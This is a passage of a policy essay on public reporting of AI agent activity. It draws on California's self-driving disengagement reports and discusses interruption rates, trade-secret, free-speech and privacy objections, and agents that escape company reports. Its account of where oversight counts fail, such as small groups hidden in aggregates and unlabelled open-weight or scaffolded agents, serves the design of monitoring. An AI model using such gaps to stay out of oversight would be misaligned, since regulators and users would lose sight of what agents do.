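The choice can differ by type of data. NASA publishes pilots' accounts after removing their identities. The encounter database that the NTSB wants could use radar data that the FAA already holds, so it would not depend on airlines' confidential records. Nothing like radar yet exists for agents. The closest equivalent would be counts based on the agent identifiers that Chan and colleagues describe. Regulators could publish those counts without breaking confidentiality promises to companies that share their own records.

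## California's disengagement reports for self-driving cars

Starting in 2014, California required self-driving car companies to report how often someone had to take control from the software, and it published the results. Airlines, by contrast, share their flight data in confidence. California's rule is the closest precedent for requiring companies to report how often people intervene when AI agents are working. The state dropped the requirement in April 2026, after companies persuaded it that other measures were more relevant to safety.

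### What companies had to report

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits that companies need to test automated cars on public roads. Many test cars have a safety driver at the wheel who takes over if something goes wrong. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as an end to automated driving because the technology had failed or because safety required the driver to take control immediately. For a car with nobody at the wheel, a disengagement occurred when safety required someone to deactivate the technology.

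Each company had to file a report by January 1 for the 12 months to the end of November. The report listed the miles each car drove itself each month. For every disengagement, it also gave the type of road, the cause in plain language, and whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger started it. Companies that ignored the rule could lose their permits. When Pegasus Technology Holdings failed to file for 2023, the DMV said it was suspending the company's permit, according to The Robot Report.

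The rule covered only tests on California's public roads. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) lists its exclusions, which include simulations, tests in other states and all driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs for commercial service. Robotaxis therefore dropped out of the figures as the public began to rely on them. AB 3061, a bill in the California Legislature's 2023–24 session, would have extended the reports to deployed cars from July 2025, but deployed cars were still exempt in February 2026.

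### Miles per disengagement

The early figures varied enormously. In the first reports, from January 2016, Bosch disclosed 625 disengagements in 942 miles, or about one every mile and a half, according to ITS International's *Autonomous car data released* (2016). A year later, Google's project, now called Waymo, accounted for 97% of all test miles and averaged about 5,000 miles between disengagements, according to Robohub's *California publishes robocar intervention reports* (2017).

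Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, published the 2025 totals for three companies, including Waymo and Zoox, which Amazon owns. Waymo had 174 disengagements in 3,346,709 miles, an average of one every 19,234 miles. Zoox had 20 in 1,213,646 miles, an average of one every 60,682 miles.

Zoox's cars appear to have needed help about a third as often as Waymo's. The gap is too large to be luck, since Zoox would have had about 63 disengagements at Waymo's rate. But 43 more takeovers, or one more every 28,000 miles, would have brought Zoox up to that rate, and companies' choices about testing and reporting could easily make that much difference. The DMV warns that the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

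Suppose a company tests one model of car for a million miles, half on city streets and half on freeways. Its drivers take over once every 5,000 miles in the city and once every 50,000 miles on freeways. The company can halve or double its score without changing the car:

| What changes | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 110 | 9,100 |
| The company does 80% of its driving on freeways | 56 | 17,900 |
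| Drivers become more cautious and take over twice as often | 220 | 4,500 |
| The company decides that half of the takeovers were unnecessary and leaves them out | 55 | 18,200 |

All three changes are realistic. Consumer Watchdog's *What We Can Learn About Autonomous Progress From California Disengagement Reports* says that some companies tested mainly in other states or in simulation, and that engineers sometimes disengaged on purpose to check their systems. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that the disengagement rate may fall simply because drivers come to trust a car more.

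The definition of a disengagement left the most room for discretion, because someone had to judge whether safety had required a takeover. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) uses "disengagement" for any end to automated driving, and notes that California's definition covers only certain safety-relevant cases. For each takeover, Waymo's researchers simulated what would have happened if the driver had not taken over. A company that relied on such simulations could conclude that many takeovers were unnecessary and didn't need reporting.

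Trends within one company are somewhat easier to interpret. Zoox averaged 1,627 miles per disengagement in 2020, according to The Robot Report, so its 2025 figure was 37 times as high. Easier roads and narrower definitions probably don't explain all of that increase. Nuro's average fell from 2,022 miles in 2019 to 646 in 2025 (the 2019 figure is from Hawkins, *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*). Consumer Watchdog took this as a bad sign for the robotaxi that Nuro is developing with Uber and Lucid. It may be, but the rate alone can't show whether Nuro's software got worse or its tests got harder.

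### Critics, researchers and defenders

In 2020, Waymo and the General Motors-backed Cruise led a backlash against the reports, arguing that the data was neither relevant nor accurate as a measure of progress (Lienert and Vengattil, 2020). The two companies had the best figures in the state at the time, with 13,219 miles per disengagement for Waymo and 12,221 for Cruise (Claims Journal, 2020), so their complaint is harder to dismiss as an excuse for poor results.

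Researchers found the reports useful but lacking in detail. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) explains that the DMV had no standard categories for causes, so each research team had to create its own. Its review of earlier studies found that system problems, such as errors in perception or planning, caused over half of disengagements. In one of those studies, people initiated 25% of the disengagements sampled. Before 2018, some companies did not make clear whether the car or the driver had initiated a disengagement.

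*Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes an analysis of the reports for 2017 to 2021 that found them repetitive and often too vague to reconstruct what had happened. It also cites a finding of one accident for every 178 disengagements. Like the disengagement rate, this ratio is ambiguous, because most of the takeovers may have been unnecessary or the drivers may have prevented many crashes.

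Even so, the reports let outsiders do research they could not have done otherwise. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) used the dates of disengagements and each car's monthly mileage to model how reliable four companies' cars were over two years. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) used the reports as a first step towards defining the crash problem for automated vehicles.

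Consumer Watchdog defended the reports in 2018, arguing that the public could use crash and disengagement reports to see how far the technology had come, according to Automotive Testing Technology International. California was the only state that required disengagement data. The disengagement rate was a poor way to rank companies, as critics said, but ending the requirement without a replacement would have left the public with only what the companies chose to publish.

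### What replaced the reports

In April 2025 the DMV proposed expanding the reports. Under the California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), companies would have reported every month, used standard categories, and counted any takeover that a test driver thought appropriate, even if a simulation later suggested it was unnecessary. The only exceptions were planned tests and cars reaching the edge of the area they were designed for. This would have removed most of the room for interpretation, but it would also have counted many takeovers unrelated to danger.

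The industry objected, and in December the DMV dropped disengagement reports altogether. It adopted the new rules on April 28, 2026. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the agency agrees with companies that disengagements often happen for routine reasons and, of the measures it considered, have the weakest link to safety.

The old rule covered only failures and takeovers that safety required, but in the same document the DMV describes it as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions". That description fits the DMV's abandoned 2025 proposal much better. If even the regulator could read the definition that broadly, it is not surprising that companies counted disengagements differently.

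The new rules replace one rate with several measures:

| Measure | What a company must report | Room for judgement |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | A test driver takes over because of a malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably | Considerable |
| Immobilisations | A driverless car gets stuck | Some |
| Hard braking | A test car loses at least 3 metres per second of speed while braking sharply for half a second or more, on a road with a limit of at least 35 mph | Little |
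| Crashes | Any crash that meets the federal criteria | Little |
| Distance | Miles driven | Little |

Companies report monthly on testing and quarterly on deployed cars, according to Transport Topics. They must now report system failures, immobilisations and mileage for deployed cars too, which closes the largest gap in the old reports. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* also requires companies to report every system failure "irrespective of the results of simulations", choose its cause from a fixed list, and file a report even when nothing went wrong.

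However, the new measure of system failures still relies on companies to judge what counts. Suppose a car misjudges a cyclist's path and the test driver grabs the wheel. If every sensor and computer was working, the company has to decide whether the misjudgement was a malfunction. Under the old rule, this was clearly a disengagement if safety required the takeover. Hard braking is a better model for an objective measure because software can detect it from the car's speed, without anyone having to judge why it happened.

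### Counting crashes

Since 2021, a federal order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. Crash reports describe outcomes, so they don't depend on how nervous a driver was. California's new rules adopt the June 2025 version of the federal order and would keep its requirements in force in the state even if the federal government rescinded it.

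Crashes are also rare, so it takes a long time to learn much from them about a small fleet. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* gives a US average of 4.7 crashes per million miles in 2018. If Nuro's cars had crashed at that rate in 2025, the company would have expected 0.7 crashes over its 157,561 test miles, with a nearly 50% chance of none. Its crash count would therefore barely distinguish a good year from a bad one. Nuro had 244 disengagements over the same distance, which provide much more data, but their meaning is uncertain.

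Specific incidents, rather than disengagement rates, seem to have prompted the DMV's toughest decisions. In 2021 Cruise averaged 42,202 miles per disengagement, according to the news site techyes. That average was weak evidence about driverless operation, since Cruise reported only 6,365 driverless miles that year. In October 2023, after several high-profile accidents, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing an unreasonable risk to the public. *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles* (Hull and Welch, 2023) reported that the company then stopped its driverless cars everywhere.

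In November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026). The 2026 rules introduced targeted restrictions like this ban, which covers only one type of road. To choose the right restriction, a regulator needs to know where the problems occur, which a company-wide average doesn't show.

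A reporting scheme based only on harmful outcomes would be less complete for AI agents than for cars, because a car crash is hard to miss but an agent's mistake in a spreadsheet may go unnoticed for months.

### Reliable agents and inattentive users

An interruption rate for agents combines how often the agent goes wrong with how often the user notices. Suppose two companies each record 1,000 runs, and users interrupt only when they spot an error:

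| | Runs with an error | Runs the user interrupts | Interruption rate | Errors nobody stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable agent, attentive users | 20 | 18 | 1.8% | 2 |
| Unreliable agent, inattentive users | 90 | 18 | 1.8% | 72 |

The two companies would publish identical rates, although the second misses 36 times as many errors. A high rate is just as ambiguous. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions in advance but interrupt more often, which could reflect better supervision or harder tasks.

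The ambiguity is probably worse for agents than it was for cars. A test driver's job is to watch the road and be ready to take over, but someone using a coding agent may be answering email in another window, unaware that the agent has gone wrong.

Some of California's old reporting fields would still be useful in reports on agents. Recording who ended a run would distinguish runs where the agent stopped to ask for help from runs where a person stepped in. Until 2017, the reports also gave the time between a car's warning and the driver taking control. The equivalent for agents would be how long someone takes to respond to an agent's warning. A long delay would be a good reason to doubt that a low interruption rate reflects careful supervision.

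Someone would have to check uninterrupted runs for errors, though, to tell the two companies in the table apart. A random sample of 100 such runs from each would contain, on average, about 0.2 errors at the first company and seven at the second.

Companies could also borrow Waymo's method of simulating what would have happened if the driver had not taken over. When a programmer stops a coding agent, the company could let a copy of the agent continue in an isolated copy of the project and check whether the interruption prevented any damage. This would be harder for an agent that negotiates with real customers. Companies should also adopt California's newer safeguard by reporting every interruption first and using the simulation only to explain the count.

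## Objections on trade secrets, free speech and privacy

Waymo and Cruise criticized California's disengagement reports as a poor measure of progress. Even if reports on AI agents used good measures, AI companies could object that the figures reveal trade secrets, that a duty to publish forces them to speak against their will, and that the data exposes the people who use the agents.

### What a rival could learn

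The commercial objection is strongest for figures that are recent, precise and broken down by industry. If a company reported 30 billion tool calls in one quarter and 45 billion in the next, while its revenue from agents rose 10%, rivals could work out that it earned about 27% less per call. That suggests either price cuts or agents that need more steps to finish a job. Run lengths would help rivals estimate the company's costs, since longer runs generally use more computing power.

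A developer's competitors could use figures by industry to decide where to sell. If activity at law firms doubled after one company launched a legal product, its competitors could send sales staff to the same firms within weeks. A new row for tax preparation might reveal a product still in trials. Cloud companies could also use the reports to charge more for capacity that a developer evidently needed.

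If every large developer had to report, each would at least see the others' figures. But small or foreign competitors that the law didn't cover would learn a lot from those figures without having to report their own.

Some of the fear about releasing usage data applies to conversations but not to aggregate counts. Nicholas describes how researchers at UC Berkeley trained a model on 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. They estimated that it reached about 90% of GPT-4's performance, for a training cost of $300. A competitor with a company's logs could try the same thing, but it could not train a model on a total such as 45 billion tool calls.

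### Three statistics and the legal test

US federal law protects information as a trade secret if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has independent economic value because others don't generally know it. California's test is similar, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive also requires secrecy, commercial value that comes from it, and reasonable steps to preserve it. A company can't meet these tests just by showing that a figure would embarrass it.

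| Statistic | What a rival could do with it | What Anthropic has already published | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total actions per quarter | Estimate demand and revenue per action | Over a billion decisions by its internal agents in August | Fairly strong while the figure is recent |
| Interruption rate by product | Criticise the product in sales pitches | 5% to 9% of turns in Claude Code, depending on the user's experience | Weak |
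| Activity by industry | Find growing markets and large customers | Software's share of tool calls on its API | Weak for broad fields, strong where one customer dominates |

Companies may want to withhold the interruption rate more than any other figure, but it has the weakest claim to trade secret protection. Knowing that users stop an agent in 9% of turns doesn't help a competitor build a better one, though a breakdown of the exact tasks on which the agent fails might.

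Reporting activity by industry can also expose customers' trade secrets. If one bank accounts for nearly all of an agent's payments, a figure for banking reveals how far that bank has automated its work. Nicholas left business services out of the proposal for chatbots partly because they raise further trade secret problems, and many agents are business services.

Voluntary publication weakens the commercial objection but doesn't defeat it. Anthropic and OpenAI evidently thought they could safely reveal how many agents they run and how many people use Codex. But they chose which figures to publish and when, and one quarter's total doesn't reveal the next quarter's. Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States have less choice, because they must publish their revenue every quarter and discuss what changed it. A total for agent activity would add to what rivals can already estimate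 about them.

Lawmakers could reduce the harm by accepting ranges, delaying publication or letting companies file in confidence. A range of 25 to 50 billion tool calls would hide the company's exact volume, but both quarters in the example fall within it, so the public would not see that activity had risen by half. A six-month delay would still let the public see the increase, though the product might have changed by then. Confidential filing would give the regulator precise and timely figures, but the public would not see them. Delay seems the best choice for totals, and interruption rates hardly need protection.

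### When a state can publish a secret

A government may be able to demand a figure even if it is a trade secret. The EU directive leaves in place laws that require companies to disclose trade secrets to the authorities or the public in the public interest. In the United States, much of the argument is about compensation, because the Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it.

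The Supreme Court applied that rule to trade secrets in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given a federal agency test data on its pesticides. From 1972 to 1978, the law guaranteed the confidentiality of such secrets, and the Court held that disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after the law changed in 1978 to allow disclosure, because it knew the terms when it applied for a licence.

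A state that wants to publish agent statistics should therefore say so before it collects any. If it gathered interruption rates under a promise of secrecy and published them later, it might owe the companies money. AI companies could reply that Monsanto accepted disclosure in exchange for a licence, but that they generally don't need a licence to sell an agent.

Oregon's drug price law tries to combine publication with protection for trade secrets. It covers medicines that cost at least $100 a month and whose price rose by 10% or more in a year. Manufacturers must report their prices, costs and revenue, and the state posts the reports online. The state may publish trade secrets only if the public interest requires it. PhRMA, the drug makers' association, argued that any use of that exception would be an unconstitutional taking. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California,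 Oregon and other western states, rejected this argument in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025).

PhRMA (2026) asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, arguing that it means a manufacturer "can never assert takings claims". That may be an overstatement, because PhRMA had challenged every possible use of the exception at once. A company might still be able to contest the publication of one particular secret.

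The exemption for trade secrets has had more effect than the exception to it. By May 2020, manufacturers had claimed 4,865 trade secrets in 1,112 reports. PhRMA put the number of claims at over 10,500 by December 2023. Oregon had not published any of the claimed secrets when the court ruled. According to Courthouse News, the state's lawyer told the judges that everything one manufacturer had claimed as secret was already public in sources such as press releases, securities filings and websites.

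AI companies would have the same incentive to claim too much information as trade secrets, and California's SB 53 already lets them redact trade secrets from their safety documents. A stricter law could require a company to explain, for each figure it withholds, who would gain from seeing it and how.

A federal judge applied a similar standard to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, covering 12 topics such as its sources and size. xAI sued in December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's argument that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public".

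In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but xAI had not alleged that its datasets were unique or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. To block a rule on agent statistics, a company would probably have to show how a specific figure would help a specific kind of competitor.

### Numbers and opinions

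The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. The content of a required disclosure largely determines how hard the law is to defend.

States can most easily require companies to disclose facts about their products. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require the missing fact because the requirement was reasonably related to preventing deception. Courts still apply this lenient test to commercial information that is "purely factual and uncontroversial". For other commercial speech, a state must show that its rule directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. Laws that force a company to express political opinions face strict scrutiny, which few survive.

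AB 587, a 2022 California law, required large social media platforms to report twice a year on whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism, misinformation and other categories, and on how many posts they had flagged in each. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and held that these provisions were probably unconstitutional because they forced companies to reveal their views on politically charged questions.

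The court blocked the requirement to report counts along with the requirement to report definitions because the law sorted the counts by the same categories. It distinguished a Texas law that required "high-level statistics" on moderation but did not name controversial topics. It did not decide whether California's remaining requirements were valid. California settled the case in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce the disputed provisions. Law professor Goldman argues in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024) that even the duty to post terms of service has serious constitutional defects.

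A year later, in the case that PhRMA brought, the same court upheld Oregon's drug price reporting requirement. It treated the reports as commercial speech because they gave economic information about products on the market. The majority also allowed Oregon to ask why a price had risen. Judge Carlos Bea dissented on that point, but accepted that the state could demand other figures, including a drug's price and its total sales revenue, which is closely comparable to a total of agent actions.

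The Ninth Circuit also distinguished between filing a report with the government and speaking directly to the public. It suggested, without deciding, that reports to an agency should not normally face strict scrutiny unless they must include political or ideological statements. It noted that the Supreme Court had recommended that a state publish fundraisers' financial forms itself, as a less intrusive option than making fundraisers recite the figures to donors.

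These decisions give a rough idea of how different duties on AI companies would fare in the western states:

| Possible duty | Closest precedent | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Report the number of tool calls and interruptions | Sales revenue in Oregon's law | Lawful |
| Explain why interruptions fell | Reasons for price rises in Oregon's law | Lawful, but open to dispute |
| Count the times agents spread misinformation | Categories in AB 587 | Unlawful |
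| Judge whether an agent's work could harm children | A California law on risks to children online, which the court subjected to strict scrutiny in 2024 | Probably unlawful |

"Risky actions" would fall somewhere in the middle, because a company would have to decide what counts as risky. Lawmakers could avoid most of that difficulty by naming observable events, such as payments above $1,000 or deletions of files that have no backup.

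The xAI case could affect the free speech objection. AB 2013 requires developers to post their summaries on their own websites, so Judge Bernal treated it as a duty to speak directly to the public. The judge found that the summaries were probably commercial speech, since they help people choose between AI products, and that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning but not a likelihood.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18, 2026. It had not published a decision by November 28, and the law remained in force, as Popular AI (2026) reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. A fixed list of agent statistics would give a clearer answer than AB 2013 does, because AB 2013's 12 topics are only a minimum.

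Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*, an analysis for a privacy professionals' association, warns that the case could invalidate or "defang" transparency laws across the country. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes its brief on the other side, which argues that courts should review leniently laws that require accurate information about commercial products. A defeat for California would most directly threaten laws that make companies publish statements themselves. If companies instead filed only numbers with an agency for it to publish, the state could still rely on the Oregon decision. New York is in a different circuit, whose judges don't have to follow that decision.

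### How a total can expose one clinic

Activity logs carry the greatest privacy risk. Nicholas notes that people use chatbots for medical advice and therapy. An agent's log may reveal even more, because the agent can open mailboxes and patient files containing information its user never typed in. If people expect strangers to read these logs, they may avoid using AI where it would help them.

Nicholas considers summary reports much safer. They can still identify someone if a group is small, even when the publisher withholds that group's figure. Here a state reports how many times agents changed patients' records without a person's approval:

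| Field | Unapproved changes |
|---|---|
| General practice | 31,400 |
| Radiology | 12,650 |
| Cardiology | 4,137 |
| Fertility treatment | Withheld |
| Total | 48,210 |

The three published fields add up to 48,187, so anyone can subtract that from the total and learn that the withheld figure is 23. If only one fertility clinic in the state uses agents, they also learn how many unapproved changes that clinic's agent made.

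The state could hide the clinic by withholding the cardiology figure too. Readers would then learn only that the two fields had 4,160 changes in total, and they would lose a figure that had exposed nobody. Readers can do the same subtraction between reports. If a company publishes one total for all its customers and another for all customers outside government, the difference is the government's use.

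The usual first defence is a minimum group size, such as ten customers. The rule has to count customers rather than actions, because a single clinic's agents can take 100,000 actions. It must also handle dominant customers. A group of 20 clinics meets the minimum, but if one of them accounts for 95% of the actions, the group's total is nearly that clinic's own figure.

Publishers can also add a random amount to every figure. Differential privacy, a formal version of this, limits how much anyone can learn about one person or organisation from the published results. Random amounts of around 50 would barely affect the general practice figure, but they could turn the clinic's 23 into 70 or a negative number.

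The random amounts have to be large enough to hide whatever one customer could contribute. If a clinic's agent makes 2,000 changes, amounts of 50 won't conceal the clinic, while amounts of around 2,000 might but could also move the cardiology figure by half. The problem is worse with agents than in an ordinary survey because one customer can run thousands of agents, whereas each person in a survey usually counts once.

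Both methods obscure small groups the most, and these may include the most dangerous uses. Suppose four laboratories run agents 900 times in a quarter to plan experiments on pathogens. If a category needed at least ten customers to be reported separately, those runs would be counted under a general category such as "science". If that category had three million runs, the pathogen work would make up 0.03% of it and could increase tenfold without anyone noticing. Anthropic's study of customers' agents had the same limitation.

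A regulator could ask for data on the small groups in confidence, as American airlines share flight data. The public report could still state how many runs the company withheld from the detailed breakdown, as long as the total covered enough customers to hide each one. People would then at least ask questions if that total rose sharply.

### Reporting without building a surveillance system

A reporting duty could also make companies record things they don't record now. Anthropic, for example, would have to start linking customers' API requests into sessions to report how long their agents run. It might also have a model read the conversations to sort activity by industry. Chan and colleagues note that deployers can choose not to store what users type. A broad logging duty could remove that choice.

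Once the logs exist, police and litigants can ask a court for them, and hackers can steal them. Approval times would help a regulator spot careless supervision, but an employer could also use them to rank staff by how quickly they work. If the duty fell on cloud companies, it would add to the concentration of power that Chan and colleagues fear.

This objection is persuasive against a duty to keep detailed logs, but much less so against a duty to report totals. When a programmer presses escape, Claude Code could add one to a count of interruptions without recording what the agent was doing. It could sort runs into bands by length, such as under a minute or over an hour, and send only the number of runs in each band. A company could take the industry from the customer's account instead of from the conversation, though this would not show that a bank was using agents for hiring. Irreversible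 actions are harder to count this way, because a person or a model has to look at an action to decide whether it can be undone.

The EU AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, but not totals. Logs let an investigator reconstruct a particular case, which is impossible from totals alone. If a company defined "interruption" badly and kept only the totals, nobody could recalculate the rate later. A law could limit this loss by requiring companies to keep full records for a small random sample of runs and delete them by a short deadline.

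## Agents that fall outside company reports

Even if a law defines a count carefully, the count can miss most agents, because a company can count only the activity it sees. In three common arrangements, a model's developer has only part of the record of an agent's activity, or none of it.

Company reports miss the most about agents that run on open-weight models. Anyone can download these models' parameters, so a hospital that runs one on its own servers sends the developer no data, and the developer may not know the hospital has a copy. Reports miss less about agents that run on third-party scaffolds, because the developer receives their API requests, but it may be unable to tell which requests belong to the same run. A cloud company may also resell a model without passing customers' data to the developer, as Amazon does on Bedrock.

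### An insurance claim handled by three models

One product can fall into all three gaps. Suppose a software firm sells insurers an agent that settles home insurance claims. To save money, the firm uses a different model for each task. An open-weight model on the firm's own servers reads the documents. A Claude model, which the firm calls through Anthropic's API, decides how much to pay. A third developer's model, which the firm rents through Bedrock, writes to the customer and sends the payment.

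A customer files an insurance claim for a flooded kitchen. The open-weight model makes 12 tool calls to open photographs, invoices and the policy. Claude makes five calls to look up past claims and repair prices. The model on Bedrock makes three, one of which pays the customer after a claims handler at the insurer clicks "approve". The next day the handler notices that the agent paid for the same dishwasher twice, and recovers the money through the insurer's accounting system.

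| Party | Tool calls it can count | Can it time the run? | Human involvement it can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the open-weight model | 0 | No | None |
| Anthropic | 5 | No | Only what the requests mention |
| Developer of the model on Bedrock | 0 | No | None |
| Amazon | Up to 3 | No | Only what the requests mention |
| Software firm | 20 | Yes | The approval |
| Insurer | Whatever the firm shares | Roughly | The approval and the correction |

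If only model developers had to report, the published figures would include five of the 20 tool calls and leave out the payment, the call a regulator would most want to know about. If Anthropic, Amazon and the software firm all reported, the figures would add up to 28 calls. Runs could be overcounted even more, since each of the three might record the same claim as a separate run.

A regulator could avoid the double counting by using the software firm's figures for the total and the other companies' figures only as a check. That works if the software firm has to report. If it is small enough to be exempt, the regulator sees eight calls from two companies and cannot tell that they belong to the same claim.

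Nobody in the table has all the information. The software firm's log shows a normal run with one approval, and only the insurer knows that the agent made a mistake. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* describes a similar division of information for HubSpot's Breeze, a tool businesses use to build their own agents. HubSpot can't anticipate everything its customers will do with an agent, and the customers can't inspect the underlying model.

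The record of what agents did is split further when agents from different organisations deal with each other. If the claims agent asks a building company's agent for a quote, the second agent makes its own tool calls, perhaps using a fourth model, so no single organisation's logs cover the whole exchange. Reid and colleagues warn that failures can arise between such agents, where no single organisation's controls reach.

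### How much use goes to open-weight models

The best public evidence comes from routing services, which give customers one interface to many companies' models and pass each request to a company that runs the chosen model. They measure use in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write.

OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens that passed through the company's service between December 2025 and November 2026. Open-weight models handled 31% of tokens in the first week and 78% in the week of November 23. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that open-weight models processed 56% of tokens in August on a second service, from the web-hosting company Vercel.

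These shares depend heavily on whether one counts tokens or spending. Closed models still took nearly three-quarters of what OpenRouter's customers spent. Combined with the token shares, that implies a token from a closed model cost roughly ten times as much as one from an open-weight model.

Token counts also exaggerate how much work long runs involve, because an agent usually sends its earlier work back to the model at every step. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens and the model rereads everything so far. A run of 10 steps then uses 55,000 tokens, while a run of 20 steps uses 210,000, which is nearly four times as many. On OpenRouter in November, customers' accounts that behaved like agents sent 79% of the tokens but made 21% of the requests.

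The 78% counts only tokens that passed through OpenRouter to models run by companies, so it also leaves out hidden use, such as a hospital running a model on its own servers. The figure shows that open-weight models are now good and cheap enough for a great deal of agent work, some of which presumably also happens in private.

OpenRouter acknowledges that it "isn't the whole market", and its customers may be unusual. *State of AI* (2026), an earlier study of over 100 trillion tokens on the same service, found that creative roleplay was surprisingly popular, and this use is probably less common at banks. In *How big is the open model economy today?*, Lambert (2026) calls all existing measurements of open models' adoption "incredibly imprecise". Amazon and Microsoft probably run a lot of open models for customers, but Lambert hasn't seen either company break down usage by type of model.

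Most claims about open-weight models rest on routing data that leave out a lot of use, as one of Lambert's figures suggests. In early November Fireworks, a company that runs open-weight models for customers, said it was serving more than 40 trillion tokens a day on models that customers had customised, which are only part of its business. That is more than 280 trillion a week, while OpenRouter processed 182 trillion across all its models in the week of November 9.

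### OpenClaw and the products in the AI Agent Index

The software that turns a model into an agent has spread outside the large companies too. OpenClaw is an open-source scaffold that people can install on their own computers and connect to a model they choose. GitHub, which hosts its code, calls it the fastest-growing project in the site's history (Cochran, 2026, *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*).

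OpenClaw's popularity on GitHub doesn't show how many copies are running or what they do. Anthropic can count the tool calls when a user connects OpenClaw to Claude, but if that user switches to an open-weight model on a home computer, the only record is on that computer. Ordering the project to report its usage wouldn't be enough, because users can delete a reporting feature from open-source software.

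The AI Agent Index describes a quite different market, in which nearly all of 30 prominent agents relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. Both descriptions can be accurate. The index covers well-known, general-purpose products that were available by the end of 2025 and that people could use without programming. OpenRouter's data run to November 2026 and come from people who chose a service that makes it easy to switch to a cheaper model. For the products in the index, three developers could together count a large share of the tool calls, at least where customers use their APIs directly. That share may be much smaller for agents that firms build for themselves.

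Nine of the 30 products let users choose among several companies' models, so even a complete list of products would not show which developer holds the records for a particular run.

The index also suggests how much companies would disclose voluntarily. Its researchers looked for 45 facts about each product, such as its price, tools and safety tests. They found no public information for 17% of all entries, compared with 56% of those on safety, evaluation and social impact (135 of 240). The share of these entries with no public information was highest for agents sold to businesses, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat products. Business agents are also the most likely to start work without anyone asking, for instance when an email arrives.

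The researchers then gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Only 23% replied at all, and four of the 30 offered substantive comments. Companies would probably respond no better to a voluntary questionnaire about run lengths and interruptions.

### Ways to count the missing agents

The simplest remedy is to make whoever runs the finished agent responsible for reporting. In the insurance example, the software firm can count all 20 tool calls whichever models it uses. A reporting duty on large deployers would also cover a bank that built its own agent on an open-weight model. Of the remedies that rely on companies' own records, this is the only one that covers agents on private hardware. It would still miss small firms, hobbyists and criminals.

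Cloud and routing services could report on many small customers at once. OpenRouter already does some of this voluntarily. Its *LLM Rankings* shows each model's tokens by day, week and month, and has sections on tool calls and on the apps that send the most traffic. For its annual report, the company also estimated which activity came from agents by scoring each API key on seven signals, including how often it called tools and how quickly one request followed another. In October, keys that scored as agents averaged 112 turns per conversation and used a tool in 80% of requests, compared with six turns and 1% for keys that scored as human.

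OpenRouter's 79% figure is probably the nearest thing to a public statistic on agents across many developers' models, and it needed no cooperation from those developers. But it describes how API keys are used, not how autonomous the agents are. OpenRouter notes that a person could be closely supervising a key that it labels as an agent. A routing service can't see approvals made in the customer's own software. A company that rents out bare computers can see even less, perhaps only that a machine was busy and for how long.

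Shared session identifiers would correct the double counting. The software firm would attach the same random label to every request in one claim, and Anthropic and Amazon would report their counts by label. A regulator could then see that the five calls and the three belonged to the same run of 20. The scheme depends on the software firm's cooperation, since the firm could drop the label or use a new one for each request. The labels would also let anyone who held both companies' records trace one customer's work across the two, so the regulator would need to match the records and delete the labels quickly.

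Few agents identify themselves consistently to the websites they visit. Seven of the 30 products in the index published stable names and network addresses by which a website could recognise them, while six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, so that a website could verify where they came from. Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the missing pieces that other controls depend on.

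Surveys can cover agents that leave no outside record. Suppose a statistics office asks 2,000 randomly chosen firms whether they run agents on their own hardware, and 10% say yes. The margin of error would be about 1.3 percentage points, which is far better than anything available now. Röttger and colleagues worry that people often don't know which model they are using, but that matters less here because a firm's IT department usually knows. The survey would give a good estimate of how many firms have such agents but a poor estimate of how often staff stop them, because few firms would have kept count.

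### Traces that outsiders find

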